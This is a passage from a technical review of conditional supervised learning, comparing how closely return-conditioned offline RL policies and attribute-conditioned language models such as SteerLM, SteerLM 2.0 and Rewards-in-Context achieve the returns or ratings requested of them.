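*Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces QCS and comes from the group behind Decision ConvFormer. QCS multiplies the value term by λ(R* − R), where R is the return of the logged episode and R* is the best possible return. The policy therefore copies good episodes and tries to improve on bad ones, but it needs to learn from the bad ones how to meet a low target. In the simple case above, if α falls from 4 for the worst episodes to 0 for the best, the three actions become 0.8, 0.83 and 1, so low and middling targets produce almost the same action.

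The measured errors fit this account. On walker2d-medium-expert, QT's error is 63.7, the same as that of a policy that always scores about 106, and QT's best score is 112.6. Its error on halfcheetah-medium is much lower, 28.1, but this doesn't indicate better tracking, because QT's best score there is 51.4 and always scoring near 50 gives the lowest error possible for a constant score.

Q-ALIGN DT penalises cases where a lower request leads to a more valuable action, so training can push actions towards lower values as well as higher ones. The method still had the highest total score over the nine datasets, 857, compared with 812 for QCS and 809 for QT. One model can therefore achieve both high returns and good tracking. The two conflict when training favours valuable actions whatever the target.

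But the order of values is less informative when all the training data come from an expert. Kim and colleagues found that a value function trained on such data gives nearly the same value to every action. A policy that picked the highest-value action scored about 0 on three expert datasets, where a Decision Transformer scored 91 to 110. On the more varied medium-replay datasets, it beat the Decision Transformer. Q-ALIGN DT may therefore need logs with varied actions. All nine of its robot datasets include data from a policy below expert level, so they don't test it on expert data alone.

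### One model with errors of 1.8 and 50.15

RADT's original paper reports an error of 1.8 on halfcheetah-medium-replay, the lowest of its 12 robot results. Yang and Zhang, who measure tracking differently, report 50.15 for the same model and dataset. On halfcheetah-medium, their figure is lower than the original, at 25.2 compared with 36.3.

| | Tanaka and colleagues | Yang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
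| Targets on HalfCheetah | 7, between the bottom 5% and top 5% of the dataset's returns | 125, from −280 to about 12,120 for every dataset |
| Meaning of 0 and 100 | Lowest and highest target for the dataset | D4RL's random and expert returns |
| Error | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
| Averaging | Error per episode, 100 episodes per target | Mean score of 30 episodes per target, then the error |
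| Training runs | 3 | 5 |

The difference in scale can't explain the higher figure, because converting the scale makes the disagreement larger. Returns in halfcheetah-medium-replay span about 5,620 points, so an error of 1.8% of the target range is at most about 100 points, or 0.8 on the D4RL scale. With seven targets, squaring the errors can raise the average by a factor of at most 2.6. Averaging over episodes first would normally lower the error.

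The choice of targets matters far more. Yang and Zhang write that they sweep from the minimum to the maximum return in each dataset, but they list only one range per robot, and the range for HalfCheetah goes from D4RL's random return to its expert return. The best return in halfcheetah-medium-replay is 4,985 points, and 72 of the 125 targets are higher than that. In halfcheetah-medium, the best return is 5,309 points, and 69 of the 125 targets are higher.

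The other seven datasets have few such targets. Based on the best returns listed in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, there are 9 of 125 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, 4 of 46 on walker2d-medium-replay, 3 of 46 on walker2d-medium and none on the other four. On hopper-medium, 4 of the 33 targets are below the lowest return in the data.

Two invented policies show how much the out-of-range targets affect the error on the two HalfCheetah datasets.

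| Policy | halfcheetah-medium-replay | halfcheetah-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Hits every in-range target exactly, then stays at the dataset's best return | 25.3 | 23.6 |
| Always earns the dataset's best return | 30.0 | 29.5 |

A policy that tracks targets perfectly within the data and one that doesn't track them at all differ by only 5 or 6 points. RADT's 25.2 on halfcheetah-medium is close to the best possible for a policy that can't exceed its data. Tanaka and colleagues' 36.3 on the same dataset can also be right, because their targets probably lay in a narrow band.

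RADT's 50.15 is too high to come mainly from in-range targets. If its scores stayed within the dataset's range, which *Skill Decision Transformer* gives as −3 to 42 points, the 53 in-range targets could account for at most about a fifth of the mean squared error, even if RADT missed each one by as much as possible. The rest must come from requests beyond the data, where RADT evidently scored far below the 42 points it could have earned. A policy that hit all 53 in-range targets exactly and scored about 7 on each of the others would have an error of about 50. The re-measured figure is therefore compatible with the original 1.8 and gives almost no information about how well RADT tracks targets within the data.

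The seven other datasets are better evidence about in-distribution targets. The table averages each paper's errors over these seven. The columns use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Yang and Zhang | Tanaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Q-ALIGN DT | 7.3 | Not tested |
| RADT | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 18.9 | 15.3 |

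The three older models rank in the same order in both papers. RADT's error is 51% lower than the Decision Transformer's in the first paper and still 32% lower in the second, where another group trained the models again and tested them on a much finer set of targets. Q-ALIGN DT's error is 44% lower than RADT's, but no other group has yet repeated that comparison.

Q-ALIGN DT also appears to track well on the two remaining HalfCheetah datasets, where its best scores are 57.1 and 65.3. A policy that tracked perfectly up to those scores and then stayed there would have errors of 16.3 and 11.9, close to the measured 17.8 and 12.4, so most of Q-ALIGN DT's error is probably due to targets it can't reach. Its lead over the older models on these datasets therefore comes from both better tracking and a higher maximum score. Separate errors for targets inside and outside each dataset's range would show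 how much each factor contributes, and Yang and Zhang's existing test runs should be enough to calculate them.

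## SteerLM and requests for helpfulness, humour and other attributes

A return is a single number, but a user requesting text may ask for several scores at once, such as high helpfulness with a little humour. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from NVIDIA, introduced an early method for such requests. The paper presented it mainly as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chat models to write what people prefer. The method was also meant to let users control individual attributes, for example to create a rude character for a video game.

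### From ratings to requests

SteerLM's training has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict human ratings. The ratings come from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations whose contributors scored each response from 0 to 1 on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9.
2. Use this attribute prediction model to relabel the data. Its predictions replace the human ratings of Open Assistant's 48,800 conversations and supply labels for 348,600 conversations from a collection that had none.
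3. Train another language model to write each response given the prompt and the label.
4. Sample new responses from that model with quality set to 9, score them with the attribute prediction model, and train on them with the scores they received.

Suppose a user asks "What's a good way to spend a day?" and wants a good answer with some humour. The model receives the prompt followed by a string such as:

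`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:6,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

During training, the label of the logged response goes where the requested scores go when the model is used. The loss is the sum of −log P(word | prompt, label, earlier words) over the words of the response. As with return-conditioned policies, the loss doesn't include the gap between the requested score and the achieved one.

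The relabelling in step 2 is meant to remove noise caused by differences between raters, since one rater's 7 may be another's 5. A single prediction model scores all the data by the same standard, but its errors enter the labels.

Step 4 gives the model some information about where its responses miss the requested scores. If a request for humour 9 produces a response that scores 4, the model then trains on that response as an example of humour 4. Dong and colleagues introduced the step to improve adherence, but they measured only its effect on overall quality, which rose from 103.7% to 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's score. NVIDIA's next paper on the method dropped the step because the gains were minimal.

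That paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, also introduced a new dataset. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three of the scales, in shortened form, are:

| Rating | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Misses the point entirely | Children can follow it | As concise as possible |
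| 1 | Slightly useful | Needs some schooling | Short, but with room to cut |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal | Needs a high school education | Average for the prompt |
| 3 | Mostly helpful | Needs university study of the subject | Fairly long |
| 4 | Does exactly what the user wanted | Reads like an expert's work | Very long or detailed |

One example in the guidelines is a prompt for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light. A response that just copies the paragraph's first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence, and 1 each for complexity and verbosity.

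### The few tests that varied the request

The two papers changed the requested level of four attributes.

| Attribute | Requests | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0, 3, 6 and 9 | Mean score from the Perspective classifier, from 0 to 1 | 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 |
| Humour | Several levels from 0 to 9 | Replies to two prompts | No scores |
| Complexity | Low to high | Mean reading grade | 8.5 to 9.1 |
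| Verbosity | Low to high | Mean length in characters | 422 to 1,125 |

For the toxicity test, Dong and colleagues took the openings of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot and got especially inappropriate replies. The average Perspective score rises with the requested toxicity, but only by 0.04 over the whole range, and more than half of that rise comes between requests of 0 and 3. If Perspective's scale matched the raters' scale, the gap at the highest request would be about −0.9, but nobody has shown that it does, so this isn't a proper error figure. The rise in the average could come from four extremely toxic responses out of 100 or from a slight increase in all of them.

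The toxicity request may also have been close to contradictory. Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 in their quality tests. If they did the same here, they requested a response that was both as good and as toxic as possible, and the training data may contain few responses like that.

The humour test shows that the same requested level can have different effects on different prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at level 9, but at level 6 and below it replied that it didn't know any. When asked how to spend a day, it listed activities at low levels, added a playful remark at level 6 and gave a flirtatious one-liner at level 9. Two prompts are too few to estimate how achieved humour varies with the requested level.

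Changing the requested complexity moved the reading grade, an estimate of the years of US schooling a text requires, by only 0.6. That seems small for a rating scale that runs from language for children to language for experts, but the reading-grade formula uses only the lengths of words and sentences. It mostly misses the difference between the two answers in Wang and colleagues' example about gravity, where the simple answer describes a force that pulls things together and the complex one mentions the curvature of spacetime.

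Verbosity had the clearest effect, with responses 2.7 times as long at the high end. Even here, character counts can't be converted into ratings, because the guidelines tell annotators to judge verbosity against what the prompt requires. A direct test would have been easy, since the attribute prediction model could have scored the same responses on the scale used for the requests.

Both papers' headline results come from a single high setting. Dong and colleagues requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. GPT-4, the judge, gave SteerLM 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score. Wang and colleagues used a similar fixed setting to score 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, which GPT-4 also judges. These figures don't measure how closely a model follows the requested values, because a model that wrote good answers regardless of the request would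 score just as well.

One comparison gives indirect evidence that the labels matter. A model trained on the Open Assistant conversations without labels reached 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score, while one trained with the human labels reached 96.2%. Conditioning on a high request therefore outperformed plain imitation, as it did for Decision Transformers on medium-replay data. The comparison does not test whether a request for quality 5 produces a response of quality 5.

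### The distribution SteerLM 2.0 aims for

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA wrote that the company's original SteerLM method "does not explicitly enforce" the requested attributes, and they proposed SteerLM 2.0 to fix this.

Write x for the prompt, y for a response and a for the requested ratings. The probability that a model writes y and that y has the ratings a can be split in two ways:

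P(y | a, x) × P(a | x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

Dividing by P(a | x) gives Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(y | x) comes from an ordinary chat model that receives only the prompt, and P(a | x, y) comes from the reward model. This is the reweighting formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues with a whole response in place of a single action. The target distribution of SteerLM 2.0 is therefore the ordinary model's distribution of responses, reweighted by how likely each response is to have the requested ratings.

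The reward model predicts one number per attribute, such as a verbosity of 2.0, but the formula requires a probability for each possible rating. Wang and colleagues rescale the prediction to a number r between 0 and 1 and spread it out with a beta distribution, a bell-shaped curve confined to that range, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). They chose 24 to match the spread of the human ratings. A predicted verbosity of 2.0 gives r = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the range is divided into five equal intervals, one per rating, a rating of 2 has a probability of 67%, and ratings of 1 and 3 have a probability of 16% each.

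With unlimited data, the original SteerLM would approach a distribution of the same form. In practice, its main training stage uses each logged response only with that response's label, and never compares several responses to the same prompt and request. SteerLM 2.0 adds this comparison.

### Training on three candidate responses

The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution P and the model's distribution Q:

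Σ P(y | a, x) log [P(y | a, x) / Q(y | a, x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The sum runs over all possible responses, far too many to list, so Wang and colleagues draw a few from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and correct for how often Q′ writes them. Each sampled response gets two weights:

w = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x)

b = Q(y | a, x) / Q′(y | a, x)

Training divides each set of weights by its sum to get w′ and b′, then raises the probability of responses with w′ above b′ and lowers it for the others. NVIDIA therefore asks users, in its *SteerLM 2.0* documentation, to store the logarithms of P(a | x, y), P(y | x) and Q′(y | a, x) with every sampled response.

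Here is an invented case in which only three responses are possible and the user requests verbosity 2.

| Response | Ordinary model, P(y) | Chance of a rating of 2 | Product | Target share | Original SteerLM, Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each product by this sum gives the target shares. Suppose each response appears once in the sample. The new model starts as a copy of the original, so b is 1 for all three.

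| Response | w | w′ | b′ at the start | w′ − b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.333 | −0.148 |
| Medium | 0.450 | 0.667 | 0.333 | +0.333 |
| Long | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.333 | −0.185 |

Training makes the medium response more likely and the other two less likely. The model stops changing when w′ equals b′ for every response, which happens when its shares match the target of 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08.

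Even at that point, the model doesn't match the requested rating as often as it could. The ordinary model has a 25% chance of getting a rating of 2, the original SteerLM has a 30% chance and the target distribution has a 46% chance, but always giving the medium response would raise this to 60%. The 46% also follows from Russo's formula, because SteerLM 2.0 is another form of conditioning on success.

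The weights could cause trouble in two other ways. They always add up to 1, so training still promotes the best sampled response even if none fits the request. They also include the ratio P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x), which is a product over all the tokens in a response. If the two models' probabilities differ by an average of 2% per token, the ratio changes by a factor of about 380 over a 300-token response, while the fit to the request differs only by a factor of 6 in the example. The weights could then depend more on this ratio than on the requested attribute.

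### What SteerLM 2.0 gained

Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 in two rounds, with ten sampled responses for each of 20,000 prompts. Because they wanted good responses, they used only one combination of attributes, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4 and complexity and verbosity set to 2. They noted that, in theory, training should cover various combinations.

| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA | Mean length in characters |
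|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 0.592 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 1 | 8.24 | 31.1 | 38.8 | 0.591 | 1,523 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 2 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 0.591 | 1,472 |

MT Bench rose by 0.11 points, and the other three benchmarks stayed level or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, which makes a small gain on it less convincing. None of the benchmarks measures how closely achieved ratings match requested ones, so the paper doesn't test whether SteerLM 2.0's responses achieve the ratings requested. Training with a single request could even have made the model less sensitive to others, because the second stage doesn't reward it for responding differently to different labels.

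When asked for verbosity 2, the model writes responses about as long as those in the HelpSteer2 dataset, which have a mean verbosity of 2.00 and a mean length of 1,493 characters. The match probably has little to do with the label, because the comparison model, which receives no request, averages 1,514 characters.

The same verbosity level can mean different lengths in different datasets. The 2023 HelpSteer model averaged 1,193 characters on MT Bench when asked for verbosity 4, fewer than the 2024 models wrote when asked for verbosity 2. The models differ in base model and training text, but the relation between length and rating had also shifted. HelpSteer's responses averaged 497 characters and a verbosity rating of 1.53. Responses in the 2024 dataset were about three times as long, but their mean rating was less than half a point higher. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered their default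 requests for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2.

In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a model using the gap between requested and achieved ratings. The model first learns from labels much as SteerLM does. It then trains on pairs of responses, with each controlled attribute scored as −|rating − request|, so when the request is 3, a response rated 3 scores higher than one rated 5. They varied the requested levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, had GPT-4 score the responses, and concluded that the model stayed controllable while its performance improved. Requests ranged from 1 to 5 but GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, so the test is better evidence that scores rise with requests than that they match them.

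These models are now old, and NVIDIA's later datasets, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), focus on preferences between responses. The original HelpSteer ratings are still in use. For example, *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward model trained partly on HelpSteer to score helpfulness and verbosity. SteerLM's format is now used mainly as a baseline. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues found that a SteerLM-style list of levels steered a small model less strongly than a plain-language instruction.

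### Attributes that move together

A label can specify any combination of ratings, but some combinations are far more common in the data than others. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²), so the other three add almost nothing to the prediction.

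The overlap is even greater in HelpSteer2, which has 21,362 responses with at least three annotators each. The means, standard deviations and correlation imply that the difference between a response's helpfulness and correctness ratings has a standard deviation of 0.43 points, so fewer than 5% of responses can have ratings two or more points apart. In a request for helpfulness 4 and correctness 1, each value is within its attribute's range, but the dataset may have hardly any examples of the combination. Wang and colleagues list this imbalance among the dataset's limitations and warn that a model may do worse on rare combinations.

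Some of these requests combine ratings that can occur together, and others don't. A response can be correct but not very helpful if it misses what the user wanted. But the guidelines give the lowest correctness rating to responses that are completely wrong or irrelevant, and such a response can't also do exactly what the user wanted. A large gap at a request for helpfulness 4 and correctness 0 would therefore be due to the contradiction in the request rather than poor tracking.

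Correlated labels are also hard for a model to learn separately, because each carries most of the information in the other. Wang and colleagues retrained the HelpSteer model five times, leaving out a different label each time. They observed that removing a label generally worsened the measure of that attribute. They took this as a sign that the model uses each of the five labels effectively, but their numbers support that for only two attributes.

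| Measure | Change without its own label | Largest change without another label |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (MT Bench) | −0.37 | −0.62, without correctness |
| Correctness (TruthfulQA) | −0.014 | −0.040, without verbosity |
| Coherence (perplexity, lower is better) | +0.10 | +0.84, without verbosity |
| Complexity (reading grade) | −0.64 | −0.39, without coherence |
| Verbosity (characters) | −171 | −107, without helpfulness |

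Only the complexity and verbosity labels affect their own measures most, and these two attributes are also the least correlated with helpfulness. When one of the other three labels is removed, the remaining labels may partly substitute for it. Some of the differences may be training noise, but they give little reason to think the model can raise correctness without changing helpfulness.

Scores can also change for attributes the user doesn't mention. When Guo and colleagues requested a harmlessness of 5, their model scored 7.30 out of 10 for harmlessness but only 4.09 for helpfulness. When they requested a helpfulness of 5, it scored 7.11 for helpfulness and 3.37 for harmlessness.

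Even when two attributes have a low correlation across a dataset, some combinations of them may be impossible for a given prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with very high helpfulness and very low verbosity. There may be no response that meets both requests, and Wang and colleagues argue that SteerLM's behaviour then becomes uncontrolled.

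They also came close to measuring adherence. They trained their own SteerLM model and chose five verbosity levels, pairing each with the highest helpfulness score that occurred with it in the data. They then used one reward model to score the responses to 2,000 prompts, but plotted only the average scores, not how far the scores were from the requested values. The requests were also demanding, since the best helpfulness score in a whole dataset may be out of reach for a typical prompt.

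Their own method avoids impossible requests by letting the user specify a trade-off between attributes instead of a score for each. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, for example, the model tries to maximise 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity. Every prompt has some response that maximises this value, but the user can no longer ask for a particular score.

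## Rewards-in-Context and requests for several reward scores at once

Trade-off weights can also steer a model trained on scores if the weights are first converted into scores to request. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this. When a user wants a balance between conflicting rewards, RiC converts the weights into a combination of scores that no response can have, so even a perfectly trained model would miss the target.

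### Training on several rewards

RiC uses several reward models to score each response in a dataset of prompts and responses. It normalizes each reward's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, rounds them to one decimal place, and writes them into the prompt as text, each after a marker that identifies the reward. A prompt might end with a harmlessness of 1.2 and a helpfulness of −0.4. As in SteerLM, the model learns to write the logged response given the prompt and the scores.

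Every label in this first stage is a combination that some response really obtained. But most responses have middling scores, and few are close to the best possible trade-offs. RiC therefore adds an online stage, in which the model generates new examples:

1. Take a random training prompt. Request the maximum for every reward except one, and a random value for the remaining one.
2. Generate a response and score it.
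3. Discard the response if none of its rewards exceeds a threshold, set at the level that 70% of responses fall below.
4. Train on the remaining responses, labelled with the scores they obtained.

Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per round and mixed in original examples that passed the same filter. The filter is fairly loose. If two rewards are independent, 1 − 0.7² = 51% of responses pass, including one with harmlessness of 1 and helpfulness of −3. In their ablation, most of the gain came from training on new responses, and the filter added only a little.

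Like SteerLM's last training step, the relabelling in step 4 could improve tracking. But the filter removes examples that score poorly on every reward, which could worsen tracking at low targets. Srivastava and colleagues gave a similar warning about agents that keep only their best episodes.

### Desired and obtained rewards

Yang and colleagues' most direct evidence on tracking comes from policies trained on a single reward. They plot the reward obtained on test prompts against the desired reward, describe the two as positively correlated, and add that the policy might be able to follow even larger requests. They don't give a slope, an error value or a point at which the curve flattens in either the text or the caption. As with the LunarLander agent, the correlation shows that the policy responds to its target, but not how accurately.

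The conversion from weights to requests needs a stronger property. Yang and colleagues define a function φ that takes the desired reward R and returns the obtained reward on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, they treat it as approximately linear:

φ(R) = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores that RiC can request. The assumption's implications depend on how the 0-to-1 scale is defined. If 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest rewards the policy can obtain, the assumption concerns only the shape of the response curve, and a policy with a slope of 0.2 could satisfy it. If they are r_min and r_max, the assumption means that the policy tracks requests perfectly.

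If φ flattens as R rises, the linear formula would give the wrong request. Suppose scores run from −4 to 4 and φ is the square root of the expression above. To obtain a reward halfway up the scale, RiC should request −2, because √(2/8) = 0.5. The linear formula instead gives a request of 0, and the policy reaches √(4/8) = 0.71 of the way up. Yang and colleagues cite their plot only as evidence that φ usually rises with R, which doesn't rule out such a curve.

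### Asking for the maximum of both

The user gives each reward a weight, and the weights add up to 1. RiC's task is to choose zᵢ, the position of each requested reward between its minimum (0) and its maximum (1). Yang and colleagues derive the choice from an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, it is to maximise

Σ wᵢzᵢ, subject to (Σ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The constraint describes which combinations are supposed to be achievable, and p sets its shape. For two rewards, p = 2 gives a quarter circle, where more of one reward means less of the other, and the solution is zᵢ = wᵢ / √(Σ wⱼ²). As p grows, the curve bulges outwards, becoming a square at p = ∞. Both rewards can then reach their maximum together, so the solution is to request the maximum of every reward, whatever the weights.

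A rule that ignores the weights can't be used for steering, so Yang and colleagues used a modified version in their main experiments. With N rewards, the rule requests the maximum score for any reward with a weight of at least 1/N. For a reward with a smaller weight w, it requests a score that is a fraction Nw of the way from the minimum to the maximum. They set the minimum and maximum by drawing 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and taking the smallest and largest, which are usually around −4 and 4.

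The table shows the requests for two rewards under this rule and two alternatives that they also tested.

| Weights | Linear in the weight | p = 2 | Modified p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −4 and 4 | −4 and 4 | −4 and 4 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | −1.6 and 1.6 | −0.8 and 3.4 | 0.8 and 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4 and 4 |

With equal weights, RiC requests a score four standard deviations above average on both rewards. Each score is at the edge of its own range, but the combination is far outside the data. If the rewards are normally distributed with correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2). For conflicting rewards with ρ = −0.5, this is 0.5, so an average of 4 is eight standard deviations above the mean. Even if the rewards were independent, only about one response in a billion would score above 4 on both, and the dataset for the assistant task has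 only 160,000 prompts.

If the quarter circle correctly described the achievable combinations, the best balanced response would score 1.7 on both rewards. A model that produced this response would have a built-in gap of −2.3 on each reward when asked for 4 and 4, and no gap when asked for 1.7 and 1.7.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of the three rules, the linear rule performed worse than the other two, which performed about equally well. If this also holds at equal weights, it suggests that the obtained rewards rise as the request goes from 0 to 1.7 but hardly change between 1.7 and 4. The same obtained reward can't be close to both requests, so at least one of them would have a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The comparison can't show whether the obtained rewards level off because the two rewards conflict or because the model doesn't distinguish between very high numbers.

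At the other end of the scale, a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0 is presumably indifferent to it, but RiC requests the lowest possible helpfulness score. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, someone asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. This reply fits the request for minimum helpfulness, but a clear refusal would have been just as harmless and more useful.

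When two rewards rise and fall together, the least plausible requests are those that put all the weight on one of them. Yang and colleagues tested RiC on two reward models with a correlation of 0.60. Accounting for that correlation, a request for scores of 4 and −4 is about nine standard deviations from the mean, while a request for 4 and 4 is only 4.5. RiC produced no clear trade-off curve, and they suspect that the model followed one reward and ignored the other. The same thing happened with text length and reading grade, whose correlation was only 0.35. This may not matter to someone who wants the highest rewards, since one response can be the best on both. But a user who wants long, simple text needs the two requested scores to have separate effects.

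### A better trade-off curve can hide a larger gap

For the main experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 2023 language model Llama-2 7B on two tasks. The first was answering questions typically put to an assistant, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The second was summarising Reddit posts, with two rewards for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post. They scored responses to 2,000 test prompts with the same reward models that had labelled the training data, averaged each reward, and plotted one average against another for a range of weights.

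RiC's curves lay outside those of two methods based on reinforcement learning, so it offered better combinations of the two rewards. It also used less compute. With two online rounds, it took 153 GPU hours on the assistant task, compared with 1,477 for training a separate model for each of five sets of weights.

These curves show which combinations of scores a model can produce, but not how close each combination is to the one requested. Three invented policies illustrate the difference. Each cell gives the scores for two rewards.

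| Requested | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Policy A meets every request exactly but has the worst trade-off curve. B and C produce the same three points, so they have the same curve, and they also have the same mean absolute gap. But C gives more of the second reward when the user asks for more of the first.

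Yang and colleagues label each point on their plots with its weight, so a reversed order like C's would be visible. The plots don't show the requested scores, but a reader can work them out from the weights. To match the request at equal weights, the average response would need a score on each reward as extreme as that of about one in 30,000 responses in the data.

None of this is a problem if the user only wants the best available compromise. An excessive request is then a way to push the model towards its limits, and the curves are the right measure of success. But the user can't expect the response to achieve the requested scores.

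### Successors that drop the numbers

In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) blame some of RiC's weaknesses on the numbers in the prompt. They argue that language models have poor number sense and can't reliably judge which training examples are closest to a requested pair of scores. Two scores from −4.0 to 4.0, in steps of 0.1, allow 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations, so the model has to generalise between many different labels.

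Their method uses about ten symbols instead. Each symbol stands for a utility function, a formula that combines the rewards into one number that rises whenever any of them rises. Each training response gets the symbol of the function that ranks it highest among the responses. For example, a response that beats 60% of the others under one function and 68% under another gets the second function's symbol, and so does a response that beats 30% and 35%. The symbol therefore shows which qualities a response favours but not how good it is, so a user can no longer request a particular reward level.

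Cheng and colleagues checked whether the model follows the symbol in its prompt by requesting the ninth function and scoring the responses with all ten. The ninth had the highest average, 0.68 on a normalised scale, while the others ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. This is weak evidence without a comparison, because the ninth function might also score highest when another function is requested. A better check would compare the ninth function's average with and without its symbol in the prompt.

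In a blind comparison of humorous and helpful answers, people preferred the new method to RiC in 46 of 60 votes. All 12 raters judged the same five pairs of answers, so the result depends heavily on those five prompts. The votes also measure preference, not how closely the rewards obtained match those requested. Cheng and colleagues don't compare the two for RiC, so it remains a hypothesis that the model interprets numbers poorly. They could test this by training the same model twice on the same reward levels, once written as numbers and once as arbitrary symbols.

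Another way to avoid impossible scores is to put the weights themselves in the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, compute each training label from a response's rewards r₁, r₂ and so on:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest reward. Only the differences between rewards affect the result. With τ = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do rewards of −2 and −3. The label again leaves out the level, so it can't ask for an impossible one. A second model, trained on the responses that people preferred, suggests suitable weights for each prompt. Liu and colleagues designed it partly to avoid the unreasonable combinations that random sampling produces, since a balance that suits a creative prompt may be wrong for a technical one.

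*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the request to two symbols, one for high reward and one for low. Its models complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The models first learn from successful attempts labelled "high" and failed ones labelled "low". Reinforcement learning then compares several attempts at the same task, but the model learns nothing from the comparison if they all succeed or all fail. Mixing the two symbols across these attempts is meant to produce both successes and failures.

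If the high symbol counts as a target of 1, the gap is the final success rate minus 1. Zhong and colleagues report a success rate of 85% for one model, a gap of −0.15, and 48.75% for another, a gap of about −0.51. Their main results don't include success rates with the low symbol, so they don't show whether the model still fails when prompted to. The second stage rewards success whichever symbol is in the prompt, which could weaken the model's response to the low symbol. QT has a similar problem on simulated robots, where training favours high-value actions whatever the target.

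### Distance from five targets at once

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, still request numeric scores and measure the distance between requested and achieved scores. They adjust the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next word, while it writes, rather than training the model on reward labels.

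A small network reads the hidden state h and predicts the scores that the finished response will get. If V(h) is the prediction and τ is now the target, the adjustment is

h ← h − α∇(V(h) − τ)²

where ∇ gives the direction in which the squared gap grows fastest and α sets the size of the step. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the target is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.8. The adjustment lowers the predicted score. At a prediction of 0.6, the push is only a third as strong if the slope of V is the same, and below 0.5 it changes direction. The prediction gives text generation something like a return-to-go, since the model can correct its course before the response is complete.

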